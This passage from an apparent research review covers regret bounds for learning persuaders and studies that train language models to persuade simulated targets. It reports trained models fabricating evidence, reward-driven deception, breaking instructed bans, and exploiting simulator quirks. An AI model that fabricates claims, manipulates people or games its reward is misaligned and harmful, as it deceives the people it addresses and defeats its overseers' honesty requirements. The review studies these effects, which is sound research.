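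How long to test messages before committing to one depends on how many people are still to come. Across 100,000 targets, committing after testing each message on 150 people would lose about 12,900 points on average, while committing after 390 would lose only about 1,950. An operator with a huge audience therefore has good reason to test for longer.

Cleverer algorithms shift gradually towards the better options instead of switching once. Even so, there is a limit to how well they can do. For bell-shaped scores, the regret of the best algorithms over a long run of $T$ targets is roughly

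$$R(T) \approx \sum_i \frac{2\sigma^2}{\Delta_i}\,\ln T$$

where $\Delta_i$ is the gap between option $i$ and the best option, and the sum runs over all the inferior options. With 100,000 targets and a standard deviation of 15, one message that is 3 points worse than the best costs about 1,700 points. Nineteen such messages cost about 33,000. If the gap is only 1.5 points, each inferior message costs twice as much, because the system needs four times as many people to rule it out and loses half as much on each. Unlike the regret in the invented curve, this total never quite levels off, since the system has to keep checking options that may only have been unlucky.

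Regret rises as the gap between two messages shrinks, but only up to a point. Messages that differ by a hundredth of a point are almost impossible to tell apart, but confusing them adds little regret. Regret is highest for gaps in between, which are too small to detect quickly but large enough to matter. In this worst case, it grows roughly with $\sqrt{KT}$, where $K$ is the number of options and $T$ is the number of targets. Average regret per target still falls as $T$ grows, but halving it takes four times as many targets. With four times as many options, keeping the average the same also takes four times as many targets.

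A persuader built on a language model can write an endless supply of messages, so it would learn slowly if it treated each one as a separate option. But it can learn about features that many messages share. The persuader built by Zhang and colleagues did this by counting successes for a short list of influence strategies. The number of people such a system needs to learn from then depends on how many features matter and how well they predict success, so it can't be calculated from a bandit formula.

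### Persuading a target who can't be fooled

A bandit algorithm treats the target as a slot machine that gives higher rewards for some messages than for others. *Bayesian persuasion*, a theory from economics, assumes instead that the target reasons perfectly. The theory is named after Bayes' rule, the formula for updating a belief when new evidence arrives.

*Bayesian Persuasion* (Kamenica and Gentzkow, 2011) describes a prosecutor who always wants a conviction and a judge who wants the right verdict. Both know that 30% of defendants are guilty. The prosecutor decides how to investigate, such as which tests to order and which witnesses to call, but must report the result honestly. The judge knows exactly how the investigation works and why the prosecutor chose it.

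Without an investigation, the judge acquits everyone, because innocence is more likely than guilt. An investigation that always uncovers the truth leads to convictions in 30% of cases. The prosecutor can do better with one that points to guilt for every guilty defendant and also for three in seven of the innocent ones. When the result points to guilt, the judge calculates

$$P(\text{guilty} \mid \text{result}) = \frac{0.3}{0.3 + 0.7 \times \tfrac{3}{7}} = 0.5$$

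When guilt and innocence are equally likely, the judge has no reason to prefer either verdict, and in the model a tie leads to conviction. The judge therefore convicts 60% of defendants while knowing that only 30% are guilty. The judge's verdict is right in 70% of cases, the same share as if they had acquitted everyone.

The prosecutor can't push the conviction rate above 60%. A rational judge's belief in the defendant's guilt after the investigation must average out to the belief beforehand, which is 30%. If the judge convicts only when that belief is at least 50%, convictions can occur in at most 60% of cases. The theory's exact ceiling provides the benchmark for regret that real studies lack. *Towards Strategic Persuasion with Language Models* (Cheng and You, 2025) uses the same framework to score language models by how much they raise the persuader's payoff above its level before persuasion.

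Little of this is manipulation. The prosecutor never lies, the judge reasons perfectly throughout, and Kamenica and Gentzkow explicitly rule out distorting or hiding a result once it is known. The theory is therefore best read as describing how much a persuader can gain by choosing which true information people receive, and how fast it can learn to achieve that gain.

### Regret when the persuader has to learn

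*Online Bayesian Persuasion* (Castiglioni, Celli and colleagues, 2020) drops the original model's assumption that the prosecutor knows what the judge wants. Its persuader faces $T$ targets in turn, each belonging to one of a finite number of types. The persuader knows which types exist and what each one wants, but not which comes next, and an adversary may have fixed the order in advance to make persuasion as hard as possible. Before each encounter, the persuader publicly commits to a policy for what to disclose. Regret compares its results with those of the best single policy in hindsight.

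Castiglioni and colleagues proved two upper bounds on a persuader's total regret over $T$ targets. The bound grows as about $T^{1/2}$ if the persuader finds out each target's type afterwards, and as about $T^{4/5}$ if it sees only what the target did. To halve the average regret per target, the persuader needs 4 times as many targets under the first bound and 32 times as many under the second.

Ordinary bandit algorithms fail here because the number of possible disclosure policies is infinite. The researchers instead estimated how common each type of target is, which is enough to predict how well any policy would do. Their persuader divides its targets into blocks. In each block, it estimates these frequencies from a few randomly chosen encounters, and in the rest it uses the policy that currently looks best.

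*Optimal Rates and Efficient Algorithms for Online Bayesian Persuasion* (Bernasconi, Celli and colleagues, 2023) showed that the much slower rate came from the algorithm, not from the poorer feedback. For a persuader who sees only actions, it achieved regret of $T^{1/2}$, up to logarithmic factors, which matches the known lower bound. An upper bound on regret guarantees the persuader a level of performance but doesn't limit how fast a better algorithm might learn. Anyone who had used the 2020 bound to forecast how slowly such systems must learn would therefore have greatly overestimated the targets' safety.

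These bounds also don't translate into actual numbers of people. Bernasconi and colleagues start from a general result in which a learner faces $D$ possible loss functions and sees only its own losses. In a persuasion problem, each type of target corresponds to one of these functions. The bound is $16D^{3/2}\sqrt{T \log T}$, where the learner can lose at most 1 per target. With ten types, the bound exceeds the largest possible loss until $T$ reaches nearly four million. A real system would presumably learn something useful long before that.

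Zu, Iyer and Xu (2021), in *Learning to Persuade on the Fly*, studied the reverse problem, in which the persuader knows what targets want but doesn't know how often each possible situation occurs. In their example, a video platform recommends videos from a new channel without knowing how often they will be good. The platform sees each video's quality before deciding whether to recommend it, and wants users to watch more than is best for them.

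The algorithm keeps a set of plausible estimates of the channel's quality. It chooses the most profitable recommendation policy that users would still be right to follow under every estimate in the set. As more videos come in, the set shrinks and the platform can use a more profitable policy. Total regret grows at most as $\sqrt{T \log T}$, and no algorithm whose recommendations stay worth following can do much better than $\sqrt{T}$ in every case. Users would also be right to follow a platform that always recommended what is best for them, but its regret would typically grow in proportion to $T$. In the courtroom example, a fully honest prosecutor would win 30 fewer convictions in every 100 cases.

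These results assume that video quality varies independently from one video to the next, with no trend, and that users care only about the current choice. They also assume that every possible state of the world has some minimum probability and that each action is the best one for a reasonably wide range of beliefs. More importantly for measuring manipulation, the platform learns entirely from the videos and gains no information from users' reactions. The $\sqrt{T}$ in this model therefore reflects how quickly the platform learns about the product and has little to do with learning about people.

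Knowing less can make a persuader learn much more slowly without changing the exponent at which regret grows. *Online Bayesian Persuasion Without a Clue* (Bacchiocchi, Castiglioni and colleagues, 2024) studies a persuader who knows neither how likely each state of the world is nor what the target wants. Regret still grows as $\sqrt{T}$, but the bound contains a factor that grows rapidly with the number of possible states and actions. The factor is 20 with three of each and 184,756 with ten of each. The paper also proves that exponential growth of this kind is unavoidable in the worst case. A persuader who starts with no knowledge in a complicated setting may therefore need an impractical number of attempts. Language models start with some knowledge because they are trained on a great deal of text about what people want.

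Outside information also seems to slow the persuader down. *Learning to Persuade Privately Informed Receivers* (Vurankaya and Topcu, 2026) models customers who choose between two actions after hearing from a sales platform and consulting a review site that the platform can't see. The platform has to work out from their decisions what the reviews reveal. Its algorithm experiments first and then commits to one policy, with a regret of at most about $T^{3/4}$, so halving the average regret takes 16 times as many customers. The review site never changes in this model, which makes the platform's task easier than it would be in practice. But a better algorithm may lower the exponent, as happened with the 2020 bound.

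Regret measures learning speed by the number of targets and leaves out computing time. Castiglioni and colleagues showed that, under a standard assumption in complexity theory, no algorithm for their problem can guarantee low regret while keeping its computation per target manageable as the problem grows. The difficulty comes from the number of possible states of the world and disappears when there are only a few.

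### Targets who talk, change and grow wary

In these models, the persuader announces its disclosure policy and sticks to it, and targets draw the correct conclusions. Real chatbots don't commit to a policy this way, and real people often misjudge what they hear. A system that can lie successfully may exceed the theoretical limit, but the theory doesn't predict how quickly it would learn to do so.

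The models also treat targets as independent of one another. *Multi-Receiver Online Bayesian Persuasion* (Castiglioni, Marchesi and colleagues, 2021) allows several targets at once but assumes that no target's payoff depends on what the others do. Bernasconi and colleagues assume the same and let the persuader send each target a private signal. If the targets compared their signals, they could learn more than the persuader meant to tell any one of them.

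People also watch each other. *Steering the Herd* (Arghal, He and colleagues, 2025) models a recommender that advises customers one after another about a restaurant. Each customer sees what the earlier ones chose. Suppose the restaurant is equally likely to be good or bad, and each recommendation is right 70% of the time. If the first two customers go, the third and everyone after should go too, even if they are advised not to, because the first two visits are stronger evidence than a single recommendation.

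Such herds would confuse a persuader that learns from results, because its log would show one success after another even though its latest messages had influenced nobody. Herds can also increase its influence. In simulations with language models as recommender and customers, Arghal and colleagues found that a recommender that planned for this copying shifted opinion far more than one that considered only the next customer. But their recommender doesn't have to learn anything about its audience, so their model gives no learning speed for this situation.

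Change over time is easier to handle in principle. Chen and colleagues describe bandit problems in which rewards drift or an adversary alters them. The persuasion models with an adversary also allow the mix of targets to vary between encounters. But the adversary must fix the whole sequence in advance, so the targets can't respond to the persuader's past behavior the way wary people do. For example, once enough customers have heard about a persuader's fake deadline, its next one works less well.

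Targets' growing suspicion can also distort these measures. If it takes one point off both invented persuaders' effects for every thousand targets, the adaptive persuader peaks at about 8.6 points after roughly a thousand targets and then declines. It never reaches the 9-point threshold, so by that measure it never learns enough to matter. Yet it still overtakes the fixed persuader after 644 targets, as before, because suspicion reduces both effects equally. Someone who tracked only the adaptive persuader would see its effect falling and might wrongly conclude that it had stopped learning.

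## Systems that learn against simulated people

The theory of online persuasion describes how fast an ideal algorithm could learn. To measure how fast a language model learns, researchers usually have it practise on another language model that plays the target. Simulated targets cost little to run, so a persuader can practise on thousands of them, and researchers can record the targets' stated beliefs after every message. Most of these studies report results only before and after training, which gives two points on a learning curve.

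### Training a prosecutor

In *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization*, Wei, Desai and colleagues (2026) trained small language models to argue for the prosecution. The 1,221 cases come from the records of the Old Bailey, London's central criminal court, between 1674 and 1913. Each case has a fixed list of evidence, which the prosecutor can see and the juror can't. If the prosecutor mentions a witness or document that isn't on the list, it has made up that evidence. False claims are much harder to count in an open debate, where a persuader can bring in any fact.

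Two versions of the open model Qwen3, with 4 billion and 8 billion weights, played the prosecutors, and a larger Qwen model played the juror. In each case the prosecutor made three arguments, and after each one the juror gave the probability that the defendant was guilty. A neutral juror started at 50%, while a stubborn juror started at 10% and was instructed to demand overwhelming proof.

Wei and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train each model for 100 steps on 1,121 of the cases, and kept the other 100 for testing. The reward was the rise in the juror's stated probability, plus a small bonus for correct formatting. With a batch size of 16, each model had at least 1,600 practice trials.

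Before training, the smaller model raised the stubborn juror's belief in guilt by 0.49 on average and the larger model raised it by 0.37. After training, both raised it by 0.86, so the ranking before training did not predict the ranking after it. The juror started out 10% sure of guilt, which made 0.90 the largest possible rise, and ended about 96% sure on average. Because both models had nearly reached the top of the scale, the experiment can't show whether either would have kept improving.

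Although the prosecutor was instructed to be honest, its fabricated claims rose from about one per case to more than six. In a case about a stolen bag of clothes, the trained model cited a handwritten note that didn't exist. It also cited surveillance video from a pub, which couldn't have existed because the collection of trials ends in 1913.

How fast manipulation appears to grow depends on how it is counted. The number of different misaligned strategies per case rose by just over 25%, while the number of fabricated claims more than quadrupled. By the end, nearly every case against the stubborn juror contained a false claim, so recording only whether a case contained one would hide most of the increase. Against the neutral juror the share was 73%, plausibly because honest evidence is often enough to convince someone who starts at 50%, so inventing more would help the model less.

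The setup probably made fabrication unusually easy to learn. The juror was told that any evidence the prosecutor revealed was true, and there was no defence lawyer to object. A target who could check the claims would have rejected some of them, and the model might then have learned to fabricate more slowly or not at all. But real people can also be poor at noticing false claims, as targets were in the experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues.

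The habit carried over to situations the models had not been trained on. Wei and colleagues tested them as an estate agent persuading a buyer to view a house and as a nutritionist advising a patient. In these conversations, the larger model made more than twice as many fabricated claims after the courtroom training as before it. Someone who trains a model to persuade in one setting could therefore make it less honest in another setting that they never test.

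### Which strategies paid

To find out what the reward encouraged, Wei and colleagues sorted persuasion into 42 strategies and classed 31 as acceptable and 11 as misaligned. They collected 8,800 conversations with the stubborn juror under varied instructions, some of which allowed the prosecutor only one strategy. For each strategy, they compared the juror's final belief in conversations with and without it. Some cases are easier to win, and some instructions work better overall, so they subtracted the average for each case and for each combination of model and instructions.

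Three of the strategies most strongly associated with higher juror belief were misaligned: inventing evidence, distorting real evidence, and telling the juror outright what probability or verdict to reach. Use of these three also grew the most during training. But some acceptable strategies, including logical argument, were also associated with higher belief. Each point of belief earned the same reward whether the model gained it honestly or dishonestly, so training could reinforce whichever strategies were easiest for the model to discover.

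These are correlations, and the same Qwen model both played the juror and labelled the strategies. If it tends to treat confident assertions as both strong evidence and coercion, that tendency could explain some of the correlation. Human annotators agreed with 95% of its labels for misaligned strategies in a sample of 30 conversations, but the sample came from models before training and from models trained with a penalty for misaligned strategies. It included no conversations from the models trained only to persuade, which fabricated the most.

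The measured increase in manipulation also depends on which strategies count as manipulative. Wei and colleagues class time pressure and appeals to guilt or fear as acceptable, whereas Akbulut and colleagues count appeals to fear and invented urgency as manipulative. A model that learned to frighten jurors with true facts would show a steep increase in manipulation under Akbulut and colleagues' list but none under Wei and colleagues' list.

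### Lies and mistakes

A prosecutor that invents a witness may be lying, or it may have lost track of which evidence is real. To tell these apart, Wei and colleagues collected 100 fabricated claims from each model before training, halfway through and at the end, and asked the model at each stage whether the claims were true. In one version of the test, the model saw the case and its evidence but not the trial. In the other, the judge interrupted the trial to ask the question, and the model had to answer truthfully.

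The fabrications became more blatant with training. At any given stage, a model recognised fabricated claims from late in training more easily than those from before training. But the models also got worse at recognising the same set of claims as training went on, and they made more mistakes during a trial than outside one. Wei and colleagues conclude that some of the fabrication is hallucination, where the model doesn't notice that a claim has no support.

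Answers given during the trial are hard to interpret, because a model trained to win over a court might also mislead the court when questioned. Answers given outside the trial are better evidence. If some fabrications are mistakes, they still mislead the juror, but a monitor that searches the model's written reasoning for signs of intent to deceive will miss them.

### Attempts to keep the persuader honest

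When Wei and colleagues defined all 42 strategies in the instructions and banned the misaligned ones, the number of misaligned strategies per case fell by 6% for the smaller model and 14% for the larger one. When they also fine-tuned the models on 614 clean conversations written by GPT-5.4 mini, the reductions rose to 45% and 16%. Training on belief change alone then reversed much of this improvement within 100 steps. In some conversations, the model acknowledged the ban in its written reasoning and then broke it in its argument.

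Changing the reward worked better. The researchers subtracted 0.3 for each misaligned strategy that the labelling model found, so three of them would cancel the largest possible gain in belief. After 200 steps, misaligned strategies had fallen by 57% for the smaller model and 55% for the larger one. The cost was slower progress at persuasion. The belief shift grew by only 27% and 26%, whereas training on belief alone had raised it by about 76% and 132%. (The starting points differed somewhat, so this comparison is rough.)

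Combining the rules, the clean examples and the penalty worked best. Misaligned strategies fell by 72% and 60%, and the belief shift grew by 31% and 49%. This gave the small models a balance between persuasion and honesty similar to that of GPT-5.4 mini and GPT-5.5.

Even so, the penalty reduced coercion more than it reduced false or distorted claims. One reason may be that it counted each strategy only once per case. A prosecutor that had invented one witness received no further penalty for inventing a second, so cutting six fabrications to one did not lower its penalty.

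Wei and colleagues also trained the models to recognise fabricated claims. The models became almost perfect at it but used about as many misaligned strategies as before. The reward still depended only on the juror's belief, so it did not discourage fabrication. A useful follow-up would test whether detection training helps when fabrication is also penalised.

### Sales, votes and engagement

*Moloch's Bargain* (El and Zou, 2025) found that practice at persuasion also increased dishonesty, but less sharply and less consistently than in the courtroom result. El and Zou trained Qwen3 and Llama 3.1 models of about 8 billion weights to write sales pitches for Amazon products, campaign statements for political candidates and social media posts about news articles. They instructed the models to stay truthful.

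For each of 1,024 training items, a model wrote two messages and 20 simulated people chose between them. The model then trained on the message most of them preferred. In a second method, it also learned to predict the reasons the simulated people gave. Each model went through the items once, so it learned from about 20,000 choices per task.

El and Zou then let each trained model compete with its untrained version on 1,024 new items. A result of 50% would mean training had made no difference. A separate language model checked the messages for false or misleading content.

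| Task and model | Training method | Share of choices won | Misleading messages before | Misleading messages after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sales, Llama | Choices and reasons | 55.9% | 2.3% | 2.6% |
| Sales, Qwen | Choices only | 50.1% | 0.9% | 1.4% |
| Elections, Llama | Choices and reasons | 54.9% | 5.1% | 6.4% |
| Social media, Qwen | Choices and reasons | 57.5% | 1.7% | 4.8% |
| Social media, Llama | Choices and reasons | 52.4% | 7.8% | 5.5% |

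El and Zou summarise their findings as small gains in performance with much larger rises in deception, such as 6.3% more sales with 14.0% more deceptive marketing. But their detailed results show that those two figures come from different training methods. One method raised sales by 6.3 points and deception by 5.7%, while the other raised sales by 5.9 points and deception by 14.0%. Their headline figures for elections also combine results from two different models. The social media figures, a 7.5-point gain with 188.6% more disinformation, come from the same model and training method.

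The percentages also look less dramatic as counts. If each model wrote one message per test item, the 14% rise is an increase from about 23 misleading sales pitches to 27, out of 1,024, which could easily be chance. The rise in Qwen's social media disinformation, from about 17 posts to 49, is too large to dismiss so easily. Across both models, both methods and all the kinds of harmful content El and Zou checked, the rate rose in 18 of 20 comparisons. The evidence for an overall increase is therefore fairly convincing, even though most of the individual changes are small.

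In one exception, the Llama model's posts became more engaging and less false, so engagement can rise without an increase in falsehood. In another, Qwen's sales pitches became slightly more misleading but hardly won any more sales, so a system can become more deceptive even when it gains almost nothing from it.

Differences in training may explain why the increases were so much smaller than in the courtroom. El and Zou's models went through the data once and only imitated the better of two messages they had already written. The prosecutors went through at least 1,600 trials, and the model changed after each batch, so each round of fabrication could build on the last. El and Zou also tested one of their models on people, who preferred the trained Llama model's product descriptions in 520 of 925 choices (56.2%), compared with 55.9% for the simulated customers.

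### Targets the system had not met

A persuader trained against one language model might learn only that model's quirks. To test this, Cheng and You trained a Llama model with 3 billion weights on about 2,700 examples, always against the same larger Llama model, which rated its support for a debatable claim from 1 to 7. They then tested the persuader on two models from other companies.

In three-round conversations, one training method raised the persuader's average effect on the model it trained against from 0.21 to 0.38 points. What it learned also worked on models it had not trained against, raising the effect from 1.34 to 1.67 on a Mistral model but only from 0.80 to 0.86 on a Qwen model.

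The choice of target made more difference than training did. Even before training, the persuader moved the Mistral model more than six times as far as it moved the familiar Llama model. If a company switched to a more compliant simulated target halfway through a project, its learning curve would jump even if the persuader had learned nothing. The choice of persuader also made more difference than training. DeepSeek-R1, a much larger model with no training on this task, moved the Llama target by 1.27 points, while training brought the small model roughly level with untrained Llama models of 8 billion and 70 billion weights.

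Cheng and You report that the trained model persuaded people by including more information and expressing its certainty more carefully. That sounds much more benign than the courtroom results, but Cheng and You didn't count false claims, and debates about controversial topics have no fixed list of evidence to check claims against. Some of the added information could therefore have been invented.

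### Feedback after every turn

When a conversation fails, the outcome alone doesn't show which of the persuader's messages went wrong. *Implicit Beliefs as Scalable Process Rewards for Strategic Persuasion* describes a way to give the persuader feedback on each turn. After each reply, software makes a temporary copy of the conversation and asks the simulated target three yes-or-no questions, such as whether it has become more open to the proposal. The software reads the probabilities that the target model assigns to "yes" and "no", then discards the copy. The persuader's reward combines the turn-to-turn change in these probabilities with the outcome of the whole conversation.

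The persuader was a Qwen3 model with 4 billion parameters. It had to get targets to commit despite their hidden reasons for resisting. One target, for example, was a hospital doctor who had spent years developing the protocol that the persuader was trying to replace. The researchers tested the model on 120 new scenarios after different amounts of training. Each training step used 64 simulated conversations. The table shows how often the target fully agreed for each weight given to the turn-by-turn signal in the reward.

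| Practice conversations | No weight | Moderate weight | Heavy weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5.0% | 5.0% | 5.0% |
| 3,200 | not tested | not tested | 30.0% |
| 3,840 | 21.7% | 52.5% | 25.0% |
| 4,480 | not tested | 50.8% | not tested |
| 5,120 | 35.8% | not tested | 17.5% |

These are among the few results in this area that look like learning curves. After 3,840 conversations, the persuader had improved by almost three times as many points with the moderate signal as with feedback on the outcome alone. How fast a persuader learns therefore depends heavily on how much it can find out from each conversation, as well as on how many conversations it has.

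Part of the reason is that the training method compares four attempts at the same scenario, and a group contributes nothing to training if all four earn the same reward. With feedback on the outcome alone, this happened in 21% of groups, and the share reached about 35% late in training as results became more alike. Under the moderate weighting, only about 10% of groups had four equal outcomes, and the turn-by-turn signal still separated the attempts in most of those.

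Giving the signal too much weight had the opposite effect. The persuader became good at making the target feel understood, but it often did not go on to get a commitment. After 5,120 conversations, it had moved about 71% of targets to a clearly favourable view, but only 22% of those fully agreed. Its success rate in the practice conversations had risen while its performance on new scenarios was getting worse, so someone who saw only the practice results would have thought it was still improving.

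The most successful version learned to ask about the target's concerns first, then offer a concrete plan and ask for a decision. Before training, about two thirds of the same model's conversations ended without a decision, and targets seldom refused outright. The trained version was also tested against two commercial models it had not trained with. Across 60 scenarios, it won full agreement from GPT-5.6 Luna 75% of the time and from Claude Haiku 4.5 45% of the time, compared with 52% from its training partner. The untrained version wasn't tested against these two models, so the results don't show how much of the gain carried over.

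None of this looks particularly manipulative, but the researchers didn't measure how often the persuader deceived the target. The persuader had good reason to cite figures and precedents that the target couldn't check. The speed is also hard to apply to real people, because a system can't copy a real person mid-conversation and ask the copy how it feels. It would have to guess from the person's replies.

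### Choosing among strategies and prompts

A persuader can also improve by learning which of several known strategies suits a situation. In *On the Adaptive Psychological Persuasion of Large Language Models*, Ju, Chen and colleagues (2025) had language models try to convince other models of false statements, such as that a writer who had worked in Munich had worked in Paris. Without guidance, the persuaders tended to repeat the same tactics, and even the best succeeded less than half the time.

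The researchers then told the models to use one of eleven strategies from psychology, such as appealing to authority or giving many arguments. This often helped; for example, telling a Llama model to create a sense of scarcity raised its success rate by 15%. But no strategy was best for every model and subject, so Ju and colleagues collected successful and failed messages for up to 3,000 false statements and trained three open models to prefer the successful ones. On 1,919 other statements, the trained models did better than the originals with most strategies, and they used a wider range of strategies without being told to.

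Every success in this study was a deception, so the gain directly measures learning to mislead, at least when the listener is a language model. But the deceptions may have been shallow. Ju and colleagues found that, before this training, listeners were noticeably less likely to repeat the false answer when the question was worded differently. A real person who believed the claim wouldn't change their mind because of the wording.

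Training on preferred and rejected messages doesn't always help with human targets either. *Successive Training Stages and Large Language Model Persuasion* reports an experiment with 835 people in which fine-tuning on persuasive arguments increased attitude change by 0.30 standard deviations. Further training on pairs of stronger and weaker arguments added only 0.03.

Selection can also work on a model's instructions (*prompts*) alone. In *prompt evolution*, a program keeps the prompts that persuade best, has a language model rewrite them, tests the new versions and repeats. If the program picks prompts that appeal to scarcity because earlier targets responded to them, it has learned, even though the model hasn't changed. It would not be learning if a researcher had improved the prompt by telling the model to use scarcity.

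The courtroom data allow a rough estimate of how many conversations such a search would need. Wei and colleagues tested 42 single-strategy instructions on 100 cases. A program that compared all 42 this way would need 4,200 conversations with one model, which is in the same range as the retraining studies. It would also need new cases to check its choice, since the best of 42 scores would be partly luck. If the correlations in that study reflect what works on the juror, the search would often choose instructions that tell the model to invent or distort evidence.

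### Memory in place of training

*MERIT* describes a persuader that improves only by adding to its memory. It plays an insurance agent who negotiates yearly renewals with 60 simulated customers between 2015 and 2025, in 643 conversations. Its memory contains records of each customer and a library of good replies. To build the library, the model wrote three possible replies for each turn in the earliest 80% of a customer's conversations, and GPT-5 chose the most persuasive and explained why it should work. Before each new reply, the system looks up the eight most relevant explanations.

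If the agent wrote about half of the messages, the library draws on roughly 8,000 turns and 24,000 candidate replies. That is about 130 turns per customer, far less practice than any of the retrained models had. However, GPT-5's explanations presumably contain much more information than a simple success or failure.

Gemini 2.5 Pro, another language model, rated the persuasive appeal of the full system's replies at 4.10 out of 5 when it ran on a small Qwen model, compared with 3.25 for the same model without any memory. With the much stronger GLM-5.1, the score was 4.74 for the full system and 3.52 without memory. Human annotators also preferred the system's replies to those of two other memory systems, but these ratings don't measure whether people would buy the insurance.

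It is hard to say how much of this gain is learning. The library stores the replies that GPT-5 preferred, regardless of what the customer did next, so a large part of the improvement could be advice from a stronger model. The researchers tried to separate the effects of the parts by removing one at a time. The small model's score fell to 2.56 without the library, and to between 2.24 and 2.57 without any one of the other parts. These scores are well below the 3.25 that the model got with no memory at all. If each part simply added something useful, removing one should not have pushed the score below 3.25. Perhaps the parts only help when combined, or perhaps an incomplete memory confuses a small model. Testing an equally long library of randomly chosen replies would have shown whether the content mattered or just the extra text.

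There is no learning curve either. The share of customers who accepted an offer stayed between 70% and 83% over the ten simulated years, but customers had accidents, lost jobs and got married, which changed how they negotiated.

A simpler loop did learn while the researchers were generating the conversations. For each customer, a program kept 36 weights, one for each possible move from one of six strategies to the next, including repeats. After each exchange, a judge model rated the recent conversation, and the program raised or lowered the weight it had just used by at most 0.005. With about 130 turns per customer, each weight changed fewer than four times on average, so a typical weight could move by at most about 0.02 in ten years. If the six options started equally likely, with weights of about 0.17 each, the program would still choose among them almost as it had on the first day.

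## How well simulated people stand in for real ones

A learning curve from simulation shows how fast a system learns to persuade a particular program. It describes a risk to people only if they respond to persuasion roughly as the program does. Several research groups compared simulated and real people directly in 2026, and most found large differences.

### Beliefs traced turn by turn

Moore, Goodman and colleagues (2026), in *A Model of Multi-turn Human Persuadability Using Probabilistic Belief Tracing*, introduced PersuasionTrace, a platform that asks targets for their belief after every message they receive. The target can be a person or a program. The researchers analysed 255 conversations, each with a different person in the United States. Participants rated their agreement with a claim from 0 to 100, and then GPT-5, which had permission to lie, argued for the other side. (Nine people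 in a control group discussed something unrelated.)

In one part of the study, 84 people discussed the claim that social media are making people stupid. The researchers set a clustering algorithm to split them into two groups. The 44 people in one group ended about 4 points closer to GPT-5's side on average, while the 40 in the other ended about 44 points closer. The second group moved a long way early in the conversation and then moved partly back. The algorithm would have produced two groups even if people varied smoothly, but the overall average of about 23 points may still describe few of these people well.

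Moore and colleagues then built a simulated target that keeps explicit track of its beliefs. It has a small network of related beliefs for each claim. For example, believing that short videos reduce attention spans makes it more likely to believe that social media are making people stupid. A language model splits each incoming message into separate points and scores them. For a point in the persuader's favour, a fixed rule multiplies the odds of the relevant belief by

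$$1 + 2f\,(p - 0.5)$$

where $p$ is how clearly the point supports the persuader's side, from 0 to 1. Its force, $f$, depends on its relevance and on whether this target responds to logic, emotion or authority. If $p$ is 0.9 and $f$ is 0.5, the odds rise by a factor of 1.4. A belief at 50% then rises to 58%, while one at 90% rises only to about 93%. A language model writes a reply to match the new beliefs.

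The researchers compared this Bayesian target with a plainly prompted language model and with a model that had the belief network in its prompt but no updating rule.

| Test | Bayesian target | Plain model | Model shown the network | People |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human-likeness, as rated by GPT-5.4 (0 to 100) | 81.3 | 64.7 | 64.2 | 80.0 |
| Average error in reproducing real people's beliefs (0 to 1) | 0.143 | 0.145 | 0.145 | 0.151 |
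| Difference between arguing for and against a claim (0 to 1) | 0.077 | 0.154 | 0.236 | not tested |
| Extra movement when the persuader only repeats the claim | −0.069 | +0.076 | +0.098 | not tested |

The impressive human-likeness result comes from a language model's ratings of 50 conversations of each kind. The error measure is a more direct test. The researchers gave each simulator the starting beliefs of the 84 people, ran three conversations per person, and averaged the errors in the final belief about the claim, the final related beliefs and the changes in those related beliefs. The Bayesian target's advantage over the plain model was only about a quarter of a point on a 100-point scale, and Moore and colleagues call it a pilot signal.

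The average error for people comes from comparing participants with others who had similar starting beliefs, and it is slightly higher than the error for any simulator. A simulator can have a lower error without behaving more like a real person, because cautious guesses near the middle keep the average error low even when they miss the difference between people whose beliefs barely change and people whose beliefs change a lot.

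The repetition test is more worrying for anyone who trains a persuader in simulation. Its persuader only stated, in every message, that the claim was true or that it was false. On average, this moved both prompted models further than GPT-5's arguments did. In one case it moved the plain model by 89 points, while GPT-5 moved it by less than one. Ranked against five leading language models, the persuader came second with the plain model as the target, first with the model shown the network, and last with the Bayesian target. The researchers didn't test it on people, but it would be very surprising if repeating one sentence persuaded them better than most leading models do.

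### Simulators built on models of belief updating

Real people don't follow Bayes' rule exactly, and psychologists and economists have equations for the ways they depart from it. Cheng, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Using Cognitive Models to Improve Language Model Simulation of Human Persuasion Games*, used these equations to specify how a simulated juror should react to evidence. Their cases come from the Old Bailey records that Wei and colleagues also used. One of the equations is Grether's model:

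$$\text{new odds} = (\text{old odds})^{\alpha} \times (\text{strength of evidence})^{\beta}$$

The strength of evidence is how many times more likely the evidence is if the defendant is guilty than if innocent. When both exponents are 1, the equation is Bayes' rule. Suppose a juror starts at 30% and hears evidence with a strength of 4. A Bayesian juror moves to 63%. A juror who underreacts, with $\beta$ at 0.5, moves only to 46% and still leans towards acquittal. Other equations describe jurors who stay close to their first opinion or who resist unwelcome conclusions.

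Large language models mostly followed such rules when Cheng and colleagues described them in a prompt, but small models did not do so reliably. The researchers therefore trained three small models with reinforcement learning, rewarding each for stating a belief close to the one the equation gave. On 150 test cases with more extreme settings than those in training, the average error fell from 0.237 to 0.175 for a Llama model, from 0.266 to 0.170 for a Qwen model and from 0.280 to 0.232 for a Mistral model, an average reduction of 26.5%.

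These errors measure how far the simulated responses are from an equation's predictions, not from real people's responses. The study's closest check against real behaviour is a comparison with historical verdicts from 446 court sessions. The researchers estimated each session's $\alpha$ and $\beta$ from its verdicts and put them in the prompt. With the stronger models, the simulated verdicts then matched the real ones roughly 4.7% to 9.1% more often than with a prompt that described a persona. Some of that gain may come just from the prompt containing information about how that court tended to decide.

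Practising against a mixture of simulated jurors also improved the persuaders. They shifted beliefs by 2.5% to 12% more than those that practised only against Bayesian jurors, even when the target was GPT-5 mini. They seem to have learned to anticipate objections and handle weak evidence more carefully. It is unknown whether they would also do better with real people.

### Learning the simulator's quirks

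The prosecutors that Wei and colleagues trained may have learned to exploit a quirk of their simulated juror. They increasingly used lines such as "I urge you to update your belief". That may work on a language model that has to report a probability after each message, but it would probably sound odd to a real juror.

The clearest test of this problem used writing assistants rather than persuaders. In *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants*, Suh, Raj and colleagues (2026) trained copies of one assistant against different simulated users. One copy trained against a language model that was simply told to play a user, and its score rose from 68.5 to 88.5 out of 100. But in a study with 283 people, participants preferred this copy to the untrained version only 50.6% of the time, no better than chance. They preferred a second copy, trained against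 a simulator fine-tuned on real users' messages, to the untrained version 58.1% of the time.

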